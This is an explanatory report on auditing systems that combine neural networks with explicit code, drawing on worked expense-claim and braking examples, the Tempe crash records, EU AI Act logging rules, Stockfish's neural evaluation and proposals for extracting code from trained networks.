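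An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. A clerk can check whether the argument supports the label by counting the nights and reading the regulations. This makes it easier to catch a wrong decision, but it doesn't help predict the next one.

### Whether small networks are easier to audit

Segerie and Gédéon wanted the networks in their readable AI systems to be small. The single network that beat their flower recogniser had only about 1,000 weights, so it should be close to the best case for an auditor.

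The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) suggests that even this may be too large to understand fully. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. Many of the networks have to find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest that the researchers describe in detail has 10 weights and works on lists of two numbers, where the second-largest is the smaller one. They calculated from its weights that it compares the two numbers almost perfectly, but counts one about 1 part in 2,048 too heavily. It therefore errs only when the numbers are nearly equal, around once in 13,000 random pairs. This calculated rate is very close to the measured one, which takes tens of thousands of trials to establish.

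They also believe they more or less understand a network with 32 weights that handles lists of three. They could not fully understand a network with 432 weights that handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time, although an ordinary program for the same task takes one line of Python. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number so far, but the other 11 are mostly too entangled to interpret. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to predict this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one can by testing it on random lists.

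| Evidence | Classifier with 1,000 weights | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Current tools can probably settle robustness for most test images within minutes | Out of reach, apart from small parts or very small models |
| Statistics | The bound is 3/n, and an auditor can collect typical photographs of flowers | The bound is also 3/n, but nobody can draw a random sample of what users will ask |
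| Looking inside | A full account may still be out of reach | Tools can reveal some of the concepts in use, but not everything that affects the answer |
| Stated reasons | None | Available, but often incomplete or wrong |

The claim that small networks are easier to audit holds for proof, although a network's design and the choice of property can matter more than its size. It holds only partly for inspecting a network's internals, where the advantage seems to shrink somewhere between 32 and 432 weights. For testing, the rule of three doesn't depend on the number of weights. The classifier is easier to test because its job is narrow, and a designer can narrow a large model's job too. A language model that only reads sellers' letters and returns one of four labels is far easier to test than the same model, with the same weights, answering any question.

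## Auditing the whole system: errors, records and guarantees

An auditor who knows how often each network is wrong still has to work out how often the whole program is wrong. Suppose a company wants software to approve its employees' expense claims. The program has 14 functions. Twelve are explicit code, including functions that convert currencies, look for duplicate claims and apply spending limits. The other two are neural. One reads the date, seller and total from a photo of the receipt, and the other is a language model that judges from the receipt and the employee's note whether the expense had a business purpose. The numbers in this example are assumed.

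```
receipt = read_receipt(claim.photo)             # network
purpose = judge_purpose(claim.note, receipt)    # language model
if purpose != "business":
    send_to_person(claim)
elif is_duplicate(receipt) or receipt.total > 200:
    send_to_person(claim)
else:
    pay(claim.employee, receipt.total)
```

### How errors combine

Say the receipt reader is wrong on 1% of claims and the language model on 3%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.99 × 0.97 of the claims, so the share with at least one wrong neural output is

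1 − 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4%

Out of 10,000 claims, 97 have only a wrong reading, 297 only a wrong purpose, and 3 have both. Some of these errors are more serious than others. If the model wrongly labels a train ticket "private", a clerk spends a few minutes on it, but if it wrongly labels a family holiday "business", the company pays for the holiday.

The 4% changes little if the errors are not independent. The total would be 400 claims if the two networks never failed on the same claim, and 300 if every misread receipt also led to a wrong purpose. The number of claims with both outputs wrong is much less certain and could be anything from 0 to 100. This number matters when a check compares the two outputs, since two wrong outputs can agree.

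A forged receipt can make the network and the language model wrong together. Suppose an employee uses an image generator to fake a photo of a receipt for a €180 dinner and writes in the note that a client was there. The network correctly reads €180, and the language model returns "business" because the story is plausible. A labelled test would probably count both outputs as right, because they match the photo and the note. But no dinner took place, so both are wrong about what happened, and for the same reason. If 50 of the 10,000 claims are like this, the number with at least one wrong output rises only from 397 to 445, but the number with both wrong rises from 3 to 53. An auditor who tests the networks on honest receipts won't find any of the extra 50.

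Explicit code can catch some forgeries, depending on what it compares. Checking that the items and tax add up to the total will catch many misread digits, but a competent forger makes the sums add up. Checking for the same amount and date on the company's card statement is much better, because the statement comes from the bank and the employee can't edit it. This check would catch the invented dinner and most misread totals, but it would miss a real family dinner that the employee paid for with the company card and described as a client meeting. It also can't cover cash, which a forger would obviously try next, so the code should send all but the smallest cash claims to a person.

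### Why the share of coded functions says little about risk

The company could truthfully report that 86% of its functions (12 of 14) are code. But every payment uses the output of both networks, and some of the coded functions may only format a monthly report. The percentage also depends on how the programmer divides up the work. Splitting the currency function into three would raise it to 87.5% without changing any payment.

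A more useful measure is how many payments change when a function gives a wrong output. The auditor can take 1,000 past claims, replace one function's output with a plausible wrong value, run the rest of the program and count the changed payments, then repeat this for each function. Replacing "private" with "business" would make the program pay every private claim that passes the duplicate and limit checks.

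The auditor should also work out the most that one wrong output can cost. The code pays the same number that it compares with 200, so it never pays more than €200 on a claim without a person's approval, whatever the networks return. An auditor can prove this from the last few lines of the program without knowing anything about the networks. But the €200 limit doesn't restrict the number of claims, so an employee with 50 forged receipts for €200 could collect €10,000. The program therefore also needs a yearly limit for each person.

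### Guarantees that depend on an assumption

Most properties worth proving depend on what the networks return. A conditional guarantee is a proof that the system behaves correctly if its neural components meet a stated assumption.

Take a car whose network estimates the distance to an obstacle ahead. The assumption is that the estimate is never more than e metres too high. Let v be the car's speed and a the rate at which its brakes slow it down. Let t be the longest possible time between one check of the distance and the moment when the brakes would take hold after the next check. The distance the car may need is

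S = v × t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The code brakes whenever

estimate − e ≤ S

We can prove that the car stops in time. At the check just before the one at which the code brakes, estimate − e was greater than S. By the assumption, the true distance was at least estimate − e, so it was also greater than S. From that point the car covers at most S, so it stops before it reaches the obstacle.

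At 14 metres per second (50 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second and t at half a second, S is 7 + 14 = 21 metres. If e is 2 metres, the car brakes when the estimate falls to 23 metres. The proof also assumes that the obstacle stands still, the road has enough grip for this braking, the car doesn't speed up, and the car is more than S away from the obstacle when the network first reports it.

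Now suppose that the network overestimates the distance to a person in a dark coat by 9 metres. When the estimate falls to 23 metres, the person is only 14 metres away. In the worst case the car covers 7 of these before the brakes take hold, which leaves 7 metres for a stop that needs 14. It hits the person at

√(14² − 2 × 7 × 7) ≈ 9.9 metres per second

or about 36 km/h. Even an estimate that is 3 metres too high, just 1 metre beyond the bound, can lead to a collision at 13 km/h. The proof is still valid in both cases. An auditor could check every step again and find no mistake, because the false statement is the assumption.

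Conformal prediction can supply a bound that holds for, say, 99% of frames, but the auditor should ask in what share of encounters with a pedestrian the bound fails. If the car checks the distance ten times a second, it travels about 1.4 metres after a single bad frame before the next check corrects the error, and the designer can allow for that. A pedestrian's dark coat, however, may distort every frame, in which case the later checks may not correct the error.

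### Checking the assumption while the system runs

Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of reasoning in their agenda for reliable robots and vehicles, because proving properties of the whole system at once takes too much computation. Each module's guarantee then depends on assumptions about the other modules. Zheng and colleagues warn that worn sensors or unfamiliar surroundings can make those assumptions false once the system is in use. They want developers to write down the assumptions and error bounds, monitor them during operation, and have the system fall back to safer behavior when one no longer holds.

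For the car, a second sensor would make this possible. If the camera and the radar are each within 2 metres of the true distance, their estimates can't differ by more than 4 metres. If they do, at least one of them is off by more than 2 metres, and the code can slow the car without identifying which one. Close agreement doesn't show that either estimate is right, because both may be wrong in the same direction.

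In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) describe how a robot that tightens screws could track its assumptions by storing each fact with its source and a confidence score. In their example, a vision model estimates with confidence 0.70 that a screw has an M3 thread, while the thread and material of the hole come from the design files, with confidence 1.00. The limit on the tightening force depends only on the hole's material and thread, so a mistake by the vision model can't raise it. The check that the screw fits the hole does depend on the vision model's estimate. Wickramarachchi et al. claim only that a plan is checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". The stored record shows an auditor which conclusions depend on an uncertain estimate, but the score helps only if about 70% of the facts scored 0.70 are true.

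Many robot programs keep no such record. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that when language models write robot programs combining calls to vision software with movements, "perception is trusted, not verified". The vision software returns an object's outline or position, and the program uses it without checking. Because the steps' probabilities of success multiply, a longer program is more likely to fail, and an early mistake may not show until the end. For example, a robot might close an oven while an ingredient is still on the table.

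Gao and colleagues propose adding explicit checks between the steps, made by a verifier separate from the model that planned the actions. The verifier can return "insufficient evidence" as a verdict. These checks should help the auditor find the first bad step. But the verifier also relies on a camera image of the table, so it can make the same mistake as the vision software, just as a forged receipt misleads both networks in the expense program. A scale under the tray would provide a more independent check than analyzing the same image again.

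### What the records of the Tempe crash showed

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, obtained detailed records from the car. The records show how the system classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

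| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
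| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system detected her early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Several of the causes were design rules that a reader could have found and questioned before the crash.

One rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. In code, it would look something like this:

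```
if new_class != old_class:
    history = []
```

She was moving towards the car's lane the whole time, and a few of her past positions would probably have been enough to predict her path without classifying her. But nearly every time the system reclassified her, it treated her as stationary again. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk were not assigned the goal of crossing the road, although the system could predict such a path for someone it had classified as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block.

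The rules for emergencies were also at fault. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than the system allowed, it held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and didn't alert the operator. If the allowed braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

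The one-second delay and a limit on how quickly braking could build up combined to keep the impact speed high. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that full permitted braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have reduced the speed at impact to about 18 mph. With the limit on build-up in place, however, the car would still have been going about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. An auditor who reviewed the rules one at a time could easily have missed this, but a simulation of the braking would have revealed it. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, quadrupled the limit, and let the system brake hard even when it couldn't prevent a collision.

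The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

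Some causes lay outside the software. The operator was supposed to be watching the road, but spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber recorded its operators on camera, but rarely checked the recordings.

### What the audit could not explain

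The records show how the system classified the woman at each moment, but not why it output "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a person pushing a bicycle. The NTSB explains that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply equally to almost any misclassification.

According to the NTSB report, the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but didn't assign them a goal of crossing. The missing goal therefore explains the wrong predicted path better than it explains the missing "pedestrian" label, although the report at one point attributes the missing label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design didn't allow for. An investigator could have looked for the cause of the label by editing the recorded sensor data, for example by removing the bicycle, and rerunning the perception software. That might have shown which part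 of the scene the label depended on, though not why the network had learned to depend on it.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reran the data on its September 2018 software and stated that this version would have correctly classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This doesn't show how much the repaired rules contributed, because the new version included other changes, and its correct label would have helped even under some of the old rules. To separate the effects, Uber would have had to test the old perception software with the new rules and the new perception software with the old rules.

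### Three questions for every decision

Auditors of ordinary business decisions face the same boundary. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturers, which have to investigate every defect and document how they handled it. If a language model does part of this work, an auditor needs more than one method to find out why the system took a step at that point, what evidence the model used and how it reached its judgment, and whether the system met its formal constraints.

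| Question | The forged €180 dinner | The Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Why this step at this point? | The label was "business", the total was under €200 and there was no duplicate | The woman was in the car's path, and avoiding her took more braking than the rules allowed |
| On what evidence? | The photo, the note and the model version, but the model's reasons are uncertain | The sensor data, but there is no known reason for the labels |
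| Were the constraints met? | Yes | Yes, the system followed its own braking rules |

The code's trace shows exactly which steps the code ran. Why a model produced a given output can be only partly explained. The system can store the model's input, but the model's account of its reasons may not match its computation. Rombach and colleagues therefore suggest marking which parts of an explanation are guaranteed by the program's structure and which are the model's best effort.

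The third question is the most likely to mislead, because the answer can be yes even when the result is terrible. In an example from Rombach and colleagues, a model rates a defect as minor, major or critical, and a rule requires the company to notify the regulator of every critical one. If the model wrongly rates a contaminated batch as minor, the rating is still one of the three allowed values, and the notification rule doesn't apply. The log then shows that the system met every constraint, even though the company never notified the regulator about the batch.

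Rombach and colleagues think designers should build such constraints into the program, because code can make it impossible to skip an approval or do the steps in the wrong order. They concede that the more useful conditions, such as whether a repair addresses the cause of a defect, are hard to prove formally, and that nobody has yet shown their full proposal to be practical. A drug company could still get some protection by having a person rate a random sample of the batches that the model classified as minor. In the expense program, someone could phone the client about one dinner in 50, which would provide evidence that isn't in the photo or the note.

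### How a model update voids earlier findings

An audit applies to one version of a system. An audit of Uber's March software, for example, doesn't cover its September software. Programmers can see every change to explicit code in its version history, but a company that rents a language model over the internet may not notice when the model changes. If the provider puts a new model behind the same name, the expense program's code and version history stay the same.

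After the network is replaced, the proof that the program never pays more than €200 without a person's approval still holds, because it never depended on the network. A conditional guarantee still follows from its assumption, but someone has to test that assumption again. Measured error rates, error bounds and checks of what a symbol means can no longer be relied on, because they describe the old network.

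The kind of mistake matters too, even if the error rate is unchanged. Suppose both the old and new models are wrong on 3% of claims, but the old model's mistakes are mostly business trips labelled "private", and the new model's are mostly private trips labelled "business". The new mistakes cost the company money, and employees may learn which stories get a private trip accepted as business.

The company doesn't always need to repeat the whole audit. It can keep 1,000 past claims with checked labels, run them through the new model and have a person look at every label that changed. The 1,000 claims should include forgeries and other rare cases, which a random sample would mostly leave out. The company should also ask the provider for a fixed, dated version of the model. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can log a checksum, a short code computed from the weights. If any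 weight changes, the checksum will almost certainly change too.

Some systems are designed to change continually. Wickramarachchi and colleagues want their screw-tightening robot to keep updating both its perception network and its written knowledge after it goes into use. In their example, repeated trouble with one kind of screw leads to a lower torque limit, from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres, after an expert has reviewed the change. The expert can read and judge that change, but not a change to the network's weights. It would be sensible to treat each new set of weights as a new component and test it before the robot uses it.

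### What EU law requires of records, and from when

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. The current text of *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation.

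This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

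The expense program is probably outside the listed areas, unless the company also uses its results to evaluate employees. Cars fall mainly under separate rules for approving vehicles.

Among the systems it covers, the Act specifies what logs must contain only for those that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log that keeps every label but not the photo it was assigned to might therefore satisfy the law in some cases, but an auditor couldn't use it to answer the question about evidence.

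The law also treats model updates more leniently than an auditor should. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. Planned regular retraining may therefore not qualify, even though error rates measured beforehand no longer apply to the retrained model. According to Legal 500, a system already in use before the date that applies to it generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so some older systems may never have to keep these logs.

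Once the duty applies, Article 26(6) of the Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that kept its expense records for only six months and audited them once a year would have lost half the year's evidence by the time of the audit. It should keep each photo, note, label and model version for as long as someone might still question the payment.

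## How much of the safety case for narrow software survives

People who want narrow, inspectable software usually expect it to be transparent, because a person can read how the program works, and limited in capability, because a program written for one job can do little else. Plain code has both properties, so advocates often treat them as a single benefit, but a neural component can remove one without removing the other.

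Nobody can tell from the weights of the tax office's digit reader how it separates a 4 from a 9, so most of the transparency is gone. But it can only turn a small picture into one of ten digits. The language model used to judge whether a home was the seller's principal residence is even harder to interpret, and the same weights can also write a computer virus or a persuasive letter. The code around the model determines what it can do to the tax office.

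| Component | Can a person read how it works? | What else could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rule | Yes | Nothing |
| Digit reader | Hardly | Almost nothing |
| Language model that returns one of four labels | No | A great deal, but the code accepts only the label |
| Language model that can send emails and run commands | No | Anything its tools permit |

In the third row, the limit comes from a few lines of explicit code. A programmer could remove it in an afternoon by adding a field for the model's comments and passing them to another program.

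### What Drexler, Aguirre and Conjecture rely on

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) relies mainly on limits to keep AI safe. Drexler describes a large collection of AI services, such as translation and engineering design, rather than one agent with goals of its own. Some of these services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligence. He accepts that deep learning is opaque and may stay that way, but argues that developers can still control a service by restricting the information and resources that enter or leave it.

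Drexler also separates what a system knows from what its task is. A translator works better if it knows a lot about the world, but its task is still only translation. This is a good defence of the language model with four labels. It is less reassuring about a general model with tools, because the same weights will translate a contract in one call and act as an agent in the next. Drexler writes that his approach mitigates the problem of controlling general AI but doesn't solve it, and that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

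*Engineering the future*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep The Future Human*, proposes composite systems of neural networks and ordinary software. Some parts may be black boxes, but none should come close to artificial general intelligence. Only the whole would be both general and highly capable, and people could follow how its parts work together. Where a system acts autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of an outcome and a reason to believe that number.

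Programs that are fairly harmless on their own can be dangerous when combined, though. A loop that connects a program that finds email addresses, one that writes letters and one that transfers money could run a fraud. The code that joins the programs therefore has to limit what they can do together.

Aguirre points out another difficulty in a note about self-driving cars. Driving is nominally a narrow task, and fairly small AI systems can do it fairly reliably, but doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. If so, designers will be most tempted to use a general model where a mistake can kill someone. Aguirre also expects composite systems to take more engineering than a single huge network, but hopes that legal limits on computation will make composite systems the more practical choice.

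The AI company Conjecture puts more weight on transparency. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, observe that programmers who add features faster than they understand them eventually get stuck. They cite an account of Oracle's database, where programmers had to run millions of tests after changing a single line because nobody understood how its thousands of settings interacted. But developers can add abilities to a neural network by adding data, so not understanding it doesn't slow them down.

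They also care about who is responsible. If a line in a social network's code made an ethnic minority's posts less popular, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. If a trained neural network does the same thing, there is no such line, and the company can blame the algorithm.

Conjecture plans to build AI from small programs that call language models for single steps. The plan takes some inspiration from Voyager, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. Anyone can read those programs, but the library came to include untidy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", so Leahy and Alfour want strict engineering rules for what an AI may add. In a later phase, developers would train an "empty" language model on patterns without facts, then add facts one by one and check what it learned from each. Leahy and Alfour say this is too expensive for them now,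 and that reverse-engineering existing models seems hopeless. For now, a trace of one of their programs ends wherever the program calls an ordinary language model.

### Whether inscrutable AI was inevitable

Legg's theorem, which some critics cite in online debates about hand-written AI, doesn't show that such plans were always bound to fail, because it depends on sequences built to defeat a particular predictor. The historical record is better evidence against the plans. From the 1990s on, statistical methods beat hand-written rules in vision, language processing and classification, while projects like Cyc kept falling short. But people wrote those rules, so the record is weaker evidence about what coding agents will manage.

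Others reply from security engineering that people get a secure product by restricting how they build it, and can't build it in any way they like and secure it afterwards. A tiny program shows why:

```
while n != 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from 6, n becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the program stops. The claim that it stops for every positive whole number is called the Collatz conjecture, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 80 years, even though anyone can read the program. A team that allows only loops with a fixed limit avoids this question, but training puts no such restriction on what billions of weights may compute.

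This argument is convincing about proof, but restrictions also exclude useful programs. Nobody has found a restricted way to build software that recognises pedestrians as well as a trained network does. A designer can still restrict everything around the network, including the values it may output.

One compromise is to let a system's knowledge of the world be opaque and require only that its goals be readable. For example, a route planner could use a network to predict travel times and one line of code to choose the fastest route. This works when the goal is as easy to measure as time. If the goal is `minimise(harm)`, an opaque network has to supply the value of `harm`, and the auditor again has to check what a symbol means.

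### How Stockfish lost its readable judgment

A chess engine looks ahead through many possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020, the engine Stockfish computed this score with a hand-written formula. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists the formula's factors, including material, king safety, mobility, threats and passed pawns. A reader could see, for instance, that the program preferred White because White's king was safer.

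On August 6, 2020, the developers added a small neural network that outputs only the total score. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network raised the engine's Elo rating by 93 points in one test and 89 in another. A 90-point lead means scoring about 63% in a match, with a draw counting as half a win. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a four-layer network that was about half as fast as the formula but accurate enough to make up for it. The network replaced the formula's readable code, and the developers had trained it to predict the score that the formula would give after looking some moves ahead.

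| Date | Change | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Developers add the network | About +90 in tests |
| September 2020 | Version 12, the first release with the network | About +130 over version 11 |
| July 2023 | Developers delete the hand-written formula | About −2 |
| February 2024 | Version 16.1, the first release without the formula | Up to +27 over version 16 |
| 2026 | Version 19 | Up to +44 over version 18 |

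The estimate for version 12 comes from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers kept both methods for nearly three years, hoping that the formula would supply ideas for the network or the search, but Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* records that it never did. The formula made up about a quarter of the code, and by then the engine used it only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the position. Removing it lost around 2 Elo points in three test matches of 100,000 games each. A copy of the project's documentation in *SF wiki exploration* puts the formula about 250 points behind the network.

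The formula was still very good. A user in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* tested version 16 without its network and found that it still ranked among the 14 or 15 best engines. Earlier versions with only the formula played far better than any human, so superhuman chess didn't require an evaluation that people can't understand. The developers gave up the readable version because they measure their engine against other engines, where 250 points is a very large gap.

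The rules of chess and the search are still explicit code. Stockfish's announcement of version 18 describes a heavily refined search that can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. It also reports a fix for a rare bug involving repeated positions, pins and en passant captures, a kind of fault that someone can trace to particular lines. The explicit code has gained some checks since the network was added. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, the program now stops with an error message if it receives an invalid position.

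A neural network took over Stockfish's evaluation of positions, probably because "White is better" has no definition that a computer can apply to most positions, whereas the rules of chess are an exact specification. One program is not enough evidence for a general law. Stockfish's judgment is no longer transparent, but its capability is still limited, since the network returns one number and the engine only plays chess.

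### Tesla's larger step

Tesla gave its neural network a much larger role than Stockfish did. In its release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached most customers in early 2024, Tesla stated that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets. Stockfish's network passes a score to an explicit search, whereas Tesla called its network "end-to-end", meaning that it turns camera images into driving decisions without hand-written rules in between. Such a system doesn't need a symbol called `pedestrian` that an auditor could check.

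After the Tempe crash, investigators could point to the rule that discarded a woman's earlier positions whenever her classification changed. If a network learned to do something similar in training, no line of code would contain that behavior. But people wrote the rules that contributed to the crash, and a network trained on careful driving might avoid such mistakes. Tesla has published little about which explicit checks remain around its driving network, so outsiders can't tell whether anything limits the network's output as firmly as the rules of chess limit Stockfish's.

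In both cases developers gave up readable rules because a network performed better. A team that wants to keep its explicit code therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on average performance, such as a law, a contract or an exact specification. Otherwise the code may be replaced the next time a network scores higher on an accuracy test.

### Extracting what a network has learned

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then extracting these into ordinary code with a proof that it meets a specification, and running only the code. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, not because they are hard to read. They therefore expect traditional software to run a good algorithm just as well once training has found it.

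That is plausible if the algorithm, once found, is short. But if a task needs gigabytes of learned detail, code that performs equally well has to contain that detail too, and may be no easier to read than the weights. The plan also needs a specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write with help from AI, but nobody knows how to write one for "this photograph shows a pedestrian".

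In the largest test of extraction described here, *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on only 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding two binary numbers. For each task, they looked for the smallest network that never made a mistake. A program then simplified the weights, sorted the network's internal states into groups, and searched for the shortest formulas that described how the network moved from one group to another.

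For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four groups, so two bits could represent them. One bit was the digit to write down and the other was the carry, as in addition taught at school. The researchers then had to work by hand in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, to show that the extracted code adds any two binary numbers, including those they hadn't tested.

The method extracted correct Python for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, wrote correct programs for 30, but the method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. A current coding agent would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo. The method failed on some tasks that look trivial, such as reporting the largest number so far, which takes one line of Python. Some networks were too noisy to sort into exact states, and others stored information in continuous values. Correct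 code could also be hard to understand. Without the simplification step, a program for adding the last five numbers was full of unexplained constants such as 472 and 483.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports results for a different task, in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. Models succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Newer models have probably improved. But these tests start from a specification, so they don't measure how well anyone can extract code from a trained network.

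Success at extracting code from networks that language models write directly is also a poor guide to how well extraction would work on trained networks. Goworek and colleagues got a perfect translation of GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network, but Astra had designed a strategy before writing it into the weights. Astra used only 815 of the 20,486 weights and made many of them so large that the network's units act as on/off switches. Ordinary training sets nearly all the weights, mostly to small values, and spreads what the network learns across them. The researchers asked Astra to describe trained game networks but didn't try to turn them into code. ARC's failure to explain a trained network of 432 weights suggests that translating them would be much harder.

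Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. Cats can't write down anything they know, while people can turn a modest part of their knowledge into code. The comparison is encouraging for science and planning, but less so for perception, since a brilliant physicist can't explain how to recognise a face any better than other people can. AI has one advantage, because it can inspect every weight of a network, while people can't inspect their own brains that way. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the necessary ability may arrive only with artificial general intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late.

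### When a hybrid is worth its cost

Suppose a company handles 100,000 expense claims a year. A general AI agent would decide 2% of them wrongly, while a hybrid with readable rules would get 3% wrong. If the average mistake costs €40, the hybrid's extra 1,000 mistakes cost €40,000 a year. The hybrid can't pay more than €200 without a person's approval, but the company could put the same limit on the agent's payment tool. The extra €40,000 would therefore buy only transparency, which is worth paying for only if somebody will use it.

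Suppose a company's expense software uses a neural network to read receipts and explicit rules to decide what to pay. Somebody will read those rules if employees can appeal, if a regulator demands reasons, or if the company often has to change the rules and needs to know the effect in advance. For an audit to be useful, the network's outputs must also be few and easy for people to check, such as the total on a receipt, and the rules must decide something important. If the auditor changes a rule and hardly any payments change, the rules are hardly worth reading.

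A hybrid isn't worthwhile when one neural label decides nearly every case and the code merely passes it on. The same is true if the network passes free text to code that acts on it, if people can't agree on what the network's symbols mean, or if the developers replace the network more often than they test it. An auditor can read most of such a program and learn very little about what it will do. The company would do better to treat the system as a black box, spend the money on testing and strictly limiting it, and leave the decision to a person if those limits can't prevent serious harm.
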